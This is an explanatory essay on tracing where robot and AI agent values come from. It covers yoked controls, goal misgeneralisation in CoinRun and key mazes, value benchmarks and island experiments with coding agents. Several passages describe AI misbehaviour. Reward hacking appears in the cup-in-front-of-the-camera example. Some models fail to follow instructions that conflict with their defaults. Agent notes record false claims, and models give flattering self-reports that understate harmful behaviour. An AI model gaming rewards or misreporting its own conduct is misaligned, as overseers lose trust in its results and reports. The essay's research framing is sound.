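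Animals can also develop individual differences without genetic differences or obvious differences in upbringing. The Amazon molly is a fish that produces genetically identical offspring. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) isolated these fish at birth in highly standardised tanks and found that they still developed substantial individual differences in behaviour. Their 2026 correction fixed an error in the fishes' body sizes and left the main findings unchanged. Tiny differences between the tanks or random events in development could explain the results, so they don't show that each fish chose its own character.

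Physical robots are never quite identical. *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots* (2023) reports that Kilobots, a type of small swarm robot, lose their calibration with use. Over eight repetitions of an experiment, one that had driven fairly straight began to veer left. If a robot arm's gripper pulled to the left like this, the arm might come to prefer whatever was on that side. To check for this, the engineer can load each arm's trained network into another arm's body. If the preference stays with the original body instead of moving with the network, it came from the hardware.

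### Changing the reward, then removing it

Next, the engineer keeps the table the same and gives new copies of the arm a different reward. If arms rewarded for learning progress stack the cups while arms rewarded for empowerment only gather them within reach, the reward accounts for the difference. Merrick made this kind of comparison by running her Lego crab with four different rewards. This test doesn't show how the gripper and cameras affect behavior, so the engineer should vary those too.

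Removing the original reward tests whether the value has become independent of whatever produced it. The result depends on whether the robot is still learning. With learning switched off, the network can't change, so every preference survives. With learning on, an ordinary reinforcement learner should lose its preference fairly soon. In the toy table, the arm's estimates are 1.62 for setting out to stack and 1 for the bell. Suppose every reward is now 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target (α = 0.5). The estimate for setting out to stack stays at 1.62 for two more stacks, because the estimates for steps nearer the finished tower have to fall first. It then falls to 1.42, 1.11 and 0.81. After five unrewarded stacks it is below the bell's estimate, so the arm tries the bell. The bell's estimate soon falls too, and eventually all the estimates approach 0.

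So if the preference lasts while the arm is learning, something other than these estimates must sustain it, such as a habit or a stored goal. For comparison, the engineer should include arms that were directly rewarded for stacking during training. If they keep stacking for just as long after the reward ends, persistence is not evidence of whose value it is.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the closest experiment to this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program in mazes with keys and locked chests. The program earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes there were twice as many keys as chests, so the program didn't need them all. It still routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which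 only delayed its reward. But the program wasn't learning during the test and was still seeking out chests, so this doesn't show that its interest in keys would survive the loss of the original reward.

### A robot that only rides along

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the robot's own choices. The engineer can do that with a yoked control, a method from animal research in which two animals have the same experience but only one determines what happens.

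The model for tracing a value to its source is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in darkness, then put them in a carousel in pairs. One kitten could walk almost freely, and its movements carried the other around in a gondola, so both saw much the same things. Suzuki, Floreano and Di Paolo recount in *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots* that only the kitten that walked learned to put out its paws as it approached a surface and to blink at an object in front of its eyes.

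For the arm, one copy, the leader, would play freely. A second copy, the twin, would make no choices and would learn from the leader's images, actions and rewards in the same order. Afterwards both would choose freely among the cups, ball and bell. The twin has to start with different random connection strengths, because if it started with the leader's and made the same updates in the same order, it would become the same network and the test would be useless.

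If the twin also comes to prefer towers, the leader's experience was enough to produce that preference even in a robot that chose none of the experience. The leader's value could still be its own, since its choices helped create the experience. The case for saying the twin's value is its own is much weaker, for the reason Mele gives in the case of Beth, who received her values from someone else.

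If the twin takes no interest in towers, it may simply have failed to learn, so the result doesn't show that a robot can form a value only by choosing its own actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, yoked pairs of game-playing programs in this way, and the passive one generally played badly although its partner learned well from the same data. Across 57 Atari games, the two programs disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average. Even an exact copy of a skilled player usually got worse quickly when it kept learning only from that player's games.

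Ostrovski and colleagues think the main reason is that the passive network misjudges actions that are rare in its data and cannot correct its errors by trying them. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data came from the passive network's own play, and disappeared at 50%. An engineer should therefore check that the twin can build a tower when it has a reason to. Letting the twin practice would help, but it would then be making some choices.

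In 1964 Russell Church pointed out that the two animals in a yoked pair are different individuals, and that the timing of events always suits the one in control better. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. According to *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), using identical copies of a program mostly removes it, because the copies differ only through chance and the experiment itself.

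Carrying an animal around also changes more than whether it chooses where to go. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) describes a later experiment with kittens that couldn't walk about but could watch moving toy cars. Their legs responded correctly when researchers tested them at an apparent drop, so the first passive kittens' deficit may have come from having nothing interesting to look at. In other yoked experiments, the passive animal can still move, but what it sees no longer matches its movements, so any deficit could come from that mismatch rather than from the lack of choice. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to avoid this by having 35 pairs of people judge the width of objects with a shared device that only one of them moved. They found no evidence that who moved the device made a difference, although some participants had used strategies that didn't depend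 on perceiving space.

Schulz shows most clearly that control and choice are different. In the first experiment, two copies of a small language model played a game of answering A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for a particular pair of answers, and its twin got the same rewards whatever it answered. When both then learned a new task, the copy with control improved faster in all eight pairs. In the second experiment, both copies trained on the same answers, which Schulz had fixed in advance. One copy's rewards followed a particular pair of answers, while the other's were unrelated to the answers. The copy whose rewards followed its answers again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs, although neither copy had chosen its answers.

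The experiment measured learning speed, not preferences, but it suggests adding a third arm to the comparison. This arm would physically carry out a script, so it would see the cups respond to its actions without having chosen them. If only the leader formed a lasting preference, choice would be a better explanation than control. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) recommends the same approach for research on perception, noting that active–passive comparisons often change several kinds of control at once, while engineers can switch each kind on and off separately in a machine.

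Many robots already learn as the carried kitten did. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) makes this comparison for robots trained on recordings of people operating them by remote control. The recordings may include the motor commands as well as what the robot sensed, which would give the robot an advantage over the kitten. If such a robot later preferred cups, the operators' choices would be the natural place to look for the source.

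### Dividing three bits

With enough robots, an engineer can put numbers on these sources. The following experiment is invented. An engineer trains 400 robots, half with a reward for learning progress and half with a reward for empowerment. Half of each group work at a table with cups, and the other half at a table with a ball, a bell and a dial. The robots end up with these preferences:

| Reward | Table | Lasting preference |
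|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Cups | 50 stack cups, 50 spin them |
| Learning progress | Ball, bell and dial | 50 bounce the ball, 50 ring the bell |
| Empowerment | Cups | 50 gather cups, 50 line them up |
| Empowerment | Ball, bell and dial | 50 hold the ball, 50 turn the dial |

There are eight preferences and each is equally common, so finding out which one a robot has is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Someone who knows only the robot's reward can narrow the eight down to four, which leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The reward therefore explains 1 bit. Knowing the table as well narrows four down to two and leaves 1 bit, so the world explains 1 bit more. The last bit is whatever made one robot stack cups while another with the same reward, at the same kind of table, spun them:

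3 bits = 1 from the reward + 1 from the world + 1 unexplained

These amounts hold only for the rewards and tables that the engineer tried. If every robot had worked with cups, the engineer would have attributed nothing to the world, however much it mattered. The number of robots also limits the result, since five robots can show at most five different preferences, or 2.32 bits.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, propose a similar measure. It is based on how much a system's present state helps predict its next one once the history of its environment is known. They say this works well when the system can't influence its environment. An arm that moves cups around does influence its environment, which soon shows the effects of the arm's own choices.

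The unexplained bit does not measure the robot's own contribution. Suppose each robot's program generated a random number on the first morning and from then on preferred stacking if the number was even and spinning if it was odd. This would also leave exactly 1 bit unexplained. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* counts something as an agent only if a non-random process inside it generates its will, and the random number fails that condition. In a simulation, the engineer could rerun the robot with the same random numbers and get the same preference every time. The unexplained part would then be 0, although the robot would have made the same choices.

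A yoked control can divide the last bit further. Suppose each of the 100 progress-rewarded robots at the cup table has a twin, and the twin ends up with its leader's preference in 90 cases, with errors equally common in both directions. The two preferences then share

1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

So about half of the unexplained bit came through the leader's experience, because a robot with different starting connections picked up that much from the experience alone. The other 0.47 bits depend on something the twins didn't share, such as the starting connections or the act of choosing.

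That still doesn't show whether the experience came about by choice or by accident. The engineer could save a leader's state each day and rerun it from there with new random numbers. If reruns from the first day split evenly between stacking and spinning, the full bit of uncertainty remains. If 80% of reruns from the fifth day lead to stacking, 0.72 bits remain, and if 99% do from the tenth, 0.08 bits remain. A sudden drop in uncertainty on the day a cup rolled under the gripper would suggest an accident. A gradual drop would fit a robot that kept returning to what it had learned to do, but a run of small accidents could look the same. To tell these apart, the engineer would have to change what the robot had learned and see whether its next choice changed.

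### Unintended, but not the robot's own

The easiest mistake is to conclude that a value is the robot's own because its designers didn't want it. The best-known example of such a value comes from a program that Langosco and colleagues trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still went skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

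This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a program trained with one reward still acts capably in a new setting but seems to pursue something else, and so does badly by that reward. It can happen when two goals go together throughout training and the unintended one is easier to learn. Here, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated value had learned a different stand-in for the coin.

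Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want because the reward formula doesn't capture what they intended. If a camera gave the arm a reward whenever one cup appeared above another, the arm could hold a cup in front of the lens and collect the reward without building anything. Rewriting the formula can fix reward hacking, but it wouldn't have helped the CoinRun program, whose formula was correct and which lost reward when it ran past the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*.

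Later work has complicated the story. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it could have been anywhere. But a baseline program got it in 55.50%, so the higher figure is little evidence that the trained program was seeking coins. The coin is often on the way, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

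The remedy was varied training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and the resulting programs coped with coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective instead. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so if the coin is away from the end in only 1 level in 1,000, a program that ignores it loses almost no reward on average. Regret is the gap between the reward a program gets and the best it could have got. Minimising the largest regret makes even one such level matter, however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under the ordinary objective but not under this one. In tests, current methods based on regret were more robust, though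 they didn't always find the ideal solution.

Under the tracing procedure, the CoinRun program's habit of running to the right clearly came from the way the researchers had laid out the levels. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained the program again in the same world with different random starting points, but copies trained in a slightly different world behaved differently. Although the researchers didn't intend the habit, it doesn't meet even the minimum standard for a self-generated value.

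A second example is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues trained another program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 programs in a simpler version of the maze. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, the number that sets a program's starting connections and selects its training mazes.

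Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many of the programs preferred the line and others preferred the gem. This happened because a computer image has separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow line appears in both the red and the green. A program that happened to learn to find the line in the green channel later went for green objects. When 100 programs had to choose between a red line and a green one on a black background, they divided roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

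These programs had the same design, reward and kind of world, yet they developed different preferences that nobody had intended. An engineer who tried to trace those preferences to their sources would leave a large part unexplained, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the selection of a colour channel arbitrary and describe the rare outliers as luck. Of 512 programs that had learned to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it was otherwise very capable. This is the best evidence that chance can give identical robots different preferences.

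According to Rolf and Crook, a goal can be new to an observer, who needs a new explanation for what the robot does, or new to the robot, which starts to use a new representation to guide its behaviour. The program's behaviour in CoinRun gave observers something new to explain. Determining whether the program represented the end of the level as a goal would require the kind of internal evidence Mini and colleagues found for their mouse.

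A value can also be self-generated even if the designers intended it. The arm's designers might have hoped it would build towers but done nothing to favour them over the ball or the bell. If half the arms then took up stacking because of what happened during their own play, the value would still be their own.

### What engineers have tried, and what would still be missing

Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure, mostly on simulated agents and mostly to study something other than values:

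| Step | On physical robots | On simulated robots and other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the preference in advance | Still a proposal | Still a proposal |
| Run copies in one world | Merrick, five runs per reward; Forestier and colleagues, three for most versions | Ramanauskas and Şimşek, over 1,000 programs |
| Run copies in several worlds | Still a proposal for lasting preferences | Langosco and colleagues, with varied coin positions |
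| Change only the reward | Merrick, four rewards | Singh and colleagues, thousands of rewards |
| Remove the original reward | Still a proposal | Only the maze with useless keys comes close |
| Add a yoked control | Still a proposal | Ostrovski and colleagues for skill, Schulz for speed of learning |

Suzuki and colleagues came close to testing a yoked robot. They let a simulated wheeled robot learn to see either while it drove itself or while fixed motor commands turned it in circles. The robot that had driven itself was later better at driving without hitting walls. But the passive robots didn't receive the active one's images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing an experience from the effect of having a better one, and they acknowledge that it isn't quite the kitten experiment. There have been too few runs on physical robots for a division into bits, and the robot dog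 in the Playground Experiment formed no lasting value to trace.

Suppose an arm passed every step. Nobody predicted its stacking, its copies took up other activities, and it kept stacking after the original reward ended. Its yoked twin could stack but didn't. If reruns also showed that the preference came from what the arm had learned rather than from a single accident, there would be good reason to say the arm had a self-generated value in the minimum sense.

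These steps would still not satisfy most of the other standards, though the log of goals that Luck and colleagues need should be easy to supply. Smithers would point out that the engineer removed the reward, not the arm. The steps also don't test whether the arm judges its own preferences, as Dworkin requires, or its final goal, as Totschnig requires, or whether it has the bodily stake that matters to Heylighen.

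Hakli and Mäkelä would still object that the preference developed from a reward the arm never chose. To answer even part of that objection, the engineer would also have to test whether the arm can deliberately weaken its preference for towers.

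## Robots run by pretrained models

A robot arm that learns only from reward can't try to weaken its preference for towers, because nothing in it represents that preference. A robot run by a pretrained model can describe a preference in words and argue against it. But its values are harder to trace, because it has preferences from pretraining before it has done anything.

Those preferences come from the model's training, which usually has three stages. The model first learns to predict human text. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, and finally on comparisons between better and worse answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models acquire values in the last two stages and found that the example answers largely determined those values. Comparisons from widely used datasets changed the values little, although comparisons built to favour one value strongly could override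 the earlier training.

People shaped the pretrained model's preferences, mostly while training it as a chatbot, and the company that later puts it in a robot wrote none of them. This fits Heylighen's view that AI's preferences are acquired and that it has no inherent values. Because the preferences formed before the robot was switched on, a tracing experiment that starts at that point would miss their origin.

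### Thirty hours on an island

The best available example of what such a system does without a task comes from Cloos and colleagues, who left thirteen agents on identical simulated islands. Each agent was Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, connected to a simulated body. Each island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text list of every object's position instead of camera images, and it could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

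Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the program cleared the agent's working context and put the objects back where they had started. Only the agent's own files carried over, and the model never changed, so an agent could retain what it learned over the thirty hours only by writing it down.

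The agents' histories diverged a lot. Eight agents reached the Spire, the island's highest point, one of them in hour 2 and another only in hour 30. Four stacked at least ten cubes in a single column. Agent 9 bowled the rock at a triangle of cubes, spelled out its name and laid out constellations. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its run arranging the cubes into pictures on the ground, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

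Cloos and colleagues found four signatures of play that philosophers and biologists had described in people and animals:

- The agents made up rules. One hopped around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground.
- They returned to old activities and varied them. A game of throw and catch grew into juggling.
- They engaged in make-believe. One laid out a clock face and stood on it as the hour hand.
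- They pursued goals for no further purpose and held them lightly. One cancelled its own juggling record after noticing that it had logged fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds, when a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down.

A language model judge gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, on each signature. But the judge added up the scores of every episode it found, so a more active agent would score higher even if each of its games was no more playful.

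Agent 12 is the best candidate for having a value. It made a new picture in 25 consecutive sessions, although each one vanished within the hour and nothing rewarded it. But its notes helped it continue, because at the start of a session it read a list of its past pictures and chose something not on it. The notes also included a claim, marked as verified, that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and advice not to waste time on climbing. The claim was false, since other agents climbed by jumping. Agent 12 may therefore have drawn pictures partly because it believed it could do little else.

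### Skills in a text file

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen fresh agents:

| Task | After thirty hours on the island | With no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
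| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The researchers then erased every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files and tested the edited and unedited versions five times on each task. Agent 2 had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. The island starts with only enough cubes for two towers, and without those notes the agent built two instead of six. Its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. Agent 1 had discovered that a cube flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that towers had to be built by throwing, so it improved when the researchers erased that note.

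This is strong evidence that the agents learned from what they did on the island, though it comes from three agents that the researchers picked. But these are skills, and an agent can have a skill without caring about using it. The same method would also work for testing a preference. An engineer could erase every mention of pictures from Agent 12's files and leave the agent alone again. The preference would seem to come from the model if the agent went back to making pictures, and from the notes if it took up something else. Deleting only the false claim about jumping would show whether the agent still preferred pictures once it could climb. The engineer could also give the notes to a fresh agent, which would be the simplest version of copying a trained robot.

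### Who made the agents curious?

The agents' files included SOUL.md, which described each agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and very fond of exploring. The file also contained an instruction not to edit it. An agent that explores an island after being given this description seems to be following instructions.

To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which suggests that Opus 4.7 didn't need to be told to be curious. However, the agents still had memory file templates with instructions to record techniques and test their hypotheses, and they still received the automatic message to carry on. Five runs are also too few to detect a modest difference, and a similar range of activities doesn't mean that the agents played in the same way or persisted with activities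 for as long.

The file wasn't enough to make other models behave this way either. The researchers gave the full instructions to five agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software and five running Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code, and both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one Codex agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The software changed along with the model, so either could explain the difference.

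An earlier experiment suggests that the model influences what an agent chooses to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents told to "do what you want" either built projects, investigated themselves or philosophised. Which one they did depended on the model and stayed stable across runs.

Cloos and colleagues don't identify the mechanism behind the play or explain how it arose, and they leave open whether the agents enjoy anything. They argue only that the agents can't just have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and what the agents learned there helped them later. This argument is convincing for the skills but less so for the interests, because bowling, basketball, constellations and Christmas trees are common on the internet, and the agents could have brought those ideas to the island from their training.

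Most likely, then, the general tendency to play came with the model, and each agent's history determined what it played at. All the copies share that tendency, so only an agent's preference for a particular kind of play could be a self-generated value. Even that preference could be luck. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one early sentence in a notes file might have led Agent 12 to its kind of play. Ruling out luck would require something like a yoked control.

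### Defaults that survive an instruction

Inherited preferences can also keep a robot from doing what its owner wants. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models that roboticists use to plan a robot's actions. They generated 8,707 household scenes, each with an image from the robot's point of view, a description of its task and a list of possible actions that favour different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her.

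When the models chose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. The researchers then told each model to put a particular value first. Sometimes this was the value behind the action it had chosen by default, and sometimes it wasn't:

| | Correct when the instruction matched the default | Correct when it conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| The ten models | 65–80% | 13–25% |
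| Choosing at random | About 35% | About 20% |
| Always repeating the default | 100% | 0% |

The last row follows from how the test works and isn't an experimental result. When the instruction conflicted with their default, the models did about as well as if they had chosen at random. If they had simply ignored the instruction, their results would have been closer to the last row. They did poorly partly because they often misidentified which value an action served. But even when they identified it correctly, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16–29% of the time.

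When a robot's preference persists despite a conflicting instruction, this shows how firmly training has fixed the preference, which has little to do with whether it is the robot's own. These models shared similar defaults before anyone had put them in a particular robot, so the defaults can't have come from a robot's history. They were also easy for developers to change. After Han and colleagues trained one of the models on examples from their scenes, its accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%.

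The result matters more for designers who hope to set a robot's values with a sentence in its instructions. A robot told to put privacy first may still tidy away someone's private papers in front of guests. Most of the models were small by current standards, and they chose from a list instead of moving anything, so a stronger model in a real home might do better, but an engineer should check that it does.

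### The same model in different software

A model needs software around it to act, which developers call a harness. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the harness affects an agent's values. They wrote 4,335 tasks that each bring two values into conflict without mentioning the conflict, and had a language model score what the agents did.

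With the same simple harness, fourteen models from ten families had similar priorities. Ten of the models ranked family loyalty first or second among fourteen everyday values, and thirteen ranked privacy last or second to last. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) likewise found that twenty models from ten providers had similar preferences among questions and work tasks, in a test where the models had to do the tasks they chose. This agreement suggests that the preferences come from similar text or training, and makes it hard to call them any one robot's own. The low ranking of privacy also matches what Han and colleagues found, but both groups used language models to generate their situations, which may have introduced the same bias.

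Dong and colleagues then ran three of the models in four harnesses. Moving GPT-5.4 from the simple harness to Codex raised its score for discomfort with ambiguity from 4.08 to 8.48. The effects also depended on the model. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

They conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family, but their comparison exaggerates the harness's relative effect. For a given model and value, scores in the four harnesses differed by more than 1 point in 74% of cases, while the models' averages differed by only 0.33 to 1.25 points. But averages over many values naturally vary less than scores for single values. Models can also differ by much more on a single value. For respect for authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash 2.09. Each value's score is also based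 on only about 26 tasks on average, so some of the smaller shifts are probably noise, though the largest are less likely to be.

The researchers also tried to make the three models rank five moral values in a prescribed order. When the order was given as an instruction in the prompt, the models put 1.3 of the five values in the right place on average, compared with one for a random order. When it was given as a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, they put 3.7 in the right place, though this figure counts only the best of three harnesses for each model.

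If a new software harness can reorder a robot's priorities, those priorities belong to the whole system, not just to the model. A routine update could then change a robot's values overnight, as the brainwashers changed Beth's. An engineer who claims a robot has a lasting value should therefore show that it survives a change of harness as well as a change of room. If it doesn't, the claim holds only for that model in that harness. Dong and colleagues haven't explored what causes the shifts, so nobody can yet predict which values an update will affect.

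### Letting an agent rewrite its values

Dworkin's standard of reflection is easier to test when an agent keeps its values in a text file. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents a short statement of values and had them improve a program over fifteen sessions. They instructed some agents to prefer bold changes ("openness") and others to take the smallest, best-tested step ("conservation"). A control group read only "You do not have any inherent values."

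In most of the experiments the agents couldn't change these statements. In a follow-up they could rewrite them in every session. The task was a puzzle about fishing, in which the program draws a boundary around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. These are the average scores from ten runs of each kind:

| Starting values | Fixed | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
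| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between openness and conservation shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The changes in openness (p = 0.009) and conservation (p = 0.045) were both statistically significant, while the control group hardly changed.

Once the agents could edit their value statements, the conservation agents improved, but the openness agents, whose original statement had worked well, did worse. If the agents had examined their values and dropped the ones that didn't work, that would explain the first result but not the second. Both groups moved towards the agents with no assigned values, which may mean that the model's defaults were returning. The agents may also have lost their values among working notes without ever deciding against them. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most of the revised statements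 had become highly specific to the task, and that they tended to grow to several times their original length.

The designers chose what the agents could revise. The agents could rewrite their values, but not the target they were scored against or a list of rules that their instructions described as "not yours to revalue". On the island, by contrast, Cloos and colleagues, who also used Claude models, locked the file that described the agent's character and let the agent write whatever it liked in its notes. An engineer could therefore make a written value unsheddable, in Mele's terms, or sheddable again, by locking or unlocking one file.

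Designers also influence how often an agent reconsiders. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents with assigned characters, from helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent rated the importance of its memories, and when the ratings added up to a set threshold, it could revise its stated values and moral boundaries. Five agents did so with a threshold of 40, two with a threshold of 80, and one with a threshold of 150. The numbers are small and each threshold was run only once, but the trend is in the expected direction, since a lower threshold gives an agent more chances to change.

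In a longer set of runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues can't tell whether this statement came from the agent's experiences, the model's training or the prompt. The prompt contained each agent's original and current descriptions side by side and a question about whether it had changed, which may imply that it should have.

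Letting a robot reconsider its values doesn't make every later choice the designer's, just as parents who let their daughter choose her own religion haven't chosen it for her. Whose choice it is becomes less clear when the permission comes with a push towards a particular answer, so an engineer should compare agents that are asked to reconsider their values with agents that are only allowed to.

Rewriting a value may also leave the agent's behaviour mostly unchanged. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an experimenter edited an agent's self-description to favour concise, decisive answers, then restored the original after the agent had built up memories under the new one. The agent stayed more decisive than it had been at the start. So if an agent deletes "I love stacking cups" from its file, an engineer still has to give it cups and see whether it stacks them. The deletion would be good evidence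 of reflection if the agent had given a reason for it, if the agent then behaved differently in situations its notes didn't cover, and if copies without that reason kept the value.

### Asking the robot

An engineer can ask a robot that talks what it values, but its answers may not match its choices. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several studies that found large gaps between models' stated and revealed preferences. A robot's answers can still be useful when there is a gap. For example, it might overstate its patience but correctly report that it is more patient with children than with adults.

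Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this kind of knowledge. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine sets of situations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own behaviour, and calculated how well the predictions matched the differences between situations. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation at all:

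| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| What it says about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| What it says about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| What it says about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| What other models say about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behave | 0.53 |

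So the models' answers reflected something about how AI systems behave in general, but little about each model in particular. In some tests all the models behaved alike, so there was little model-specific behaviour to predict. But in two tests of agents following company policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and the correlations for self-reports based on a description were only 0.01 and 0.08. The largest models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than smaller ones. The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general was a more flattering answer, with estimates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

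A robot's claim to love stacking cups is weak evidence that it does, because it may be repeating what robots say in stories or playing the character its instructions describe. If an agent has read that it is naturally curious, its claim to be curious adds no evidence that it is.

An agent with a diary is a slightly different case. Agent 12 could have correctly told an interviewer that it liked making pictures, because its notes recorded this. Blandfort and Pawar tested something close to this by showing models a record of their own past behaviour, which raised the correlation to 0.19. But another model's predictions from the same record reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, which an engineer can read without asking the robot. The diary can also be wrong. The juggling agent on the island had recorded ten perfect cycles and built a monument to them before it realised that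 most of its catches weren't real.

Self-reports are still an easy source of ideas about what to test. If the robot mentions cups, the engineer can put cups and blocks in front of it and see what it does. The report would itself be evidence if it predicted the robot's later choices better than reports from copies of the robot did, and better than an outsider could after reading the same diary.
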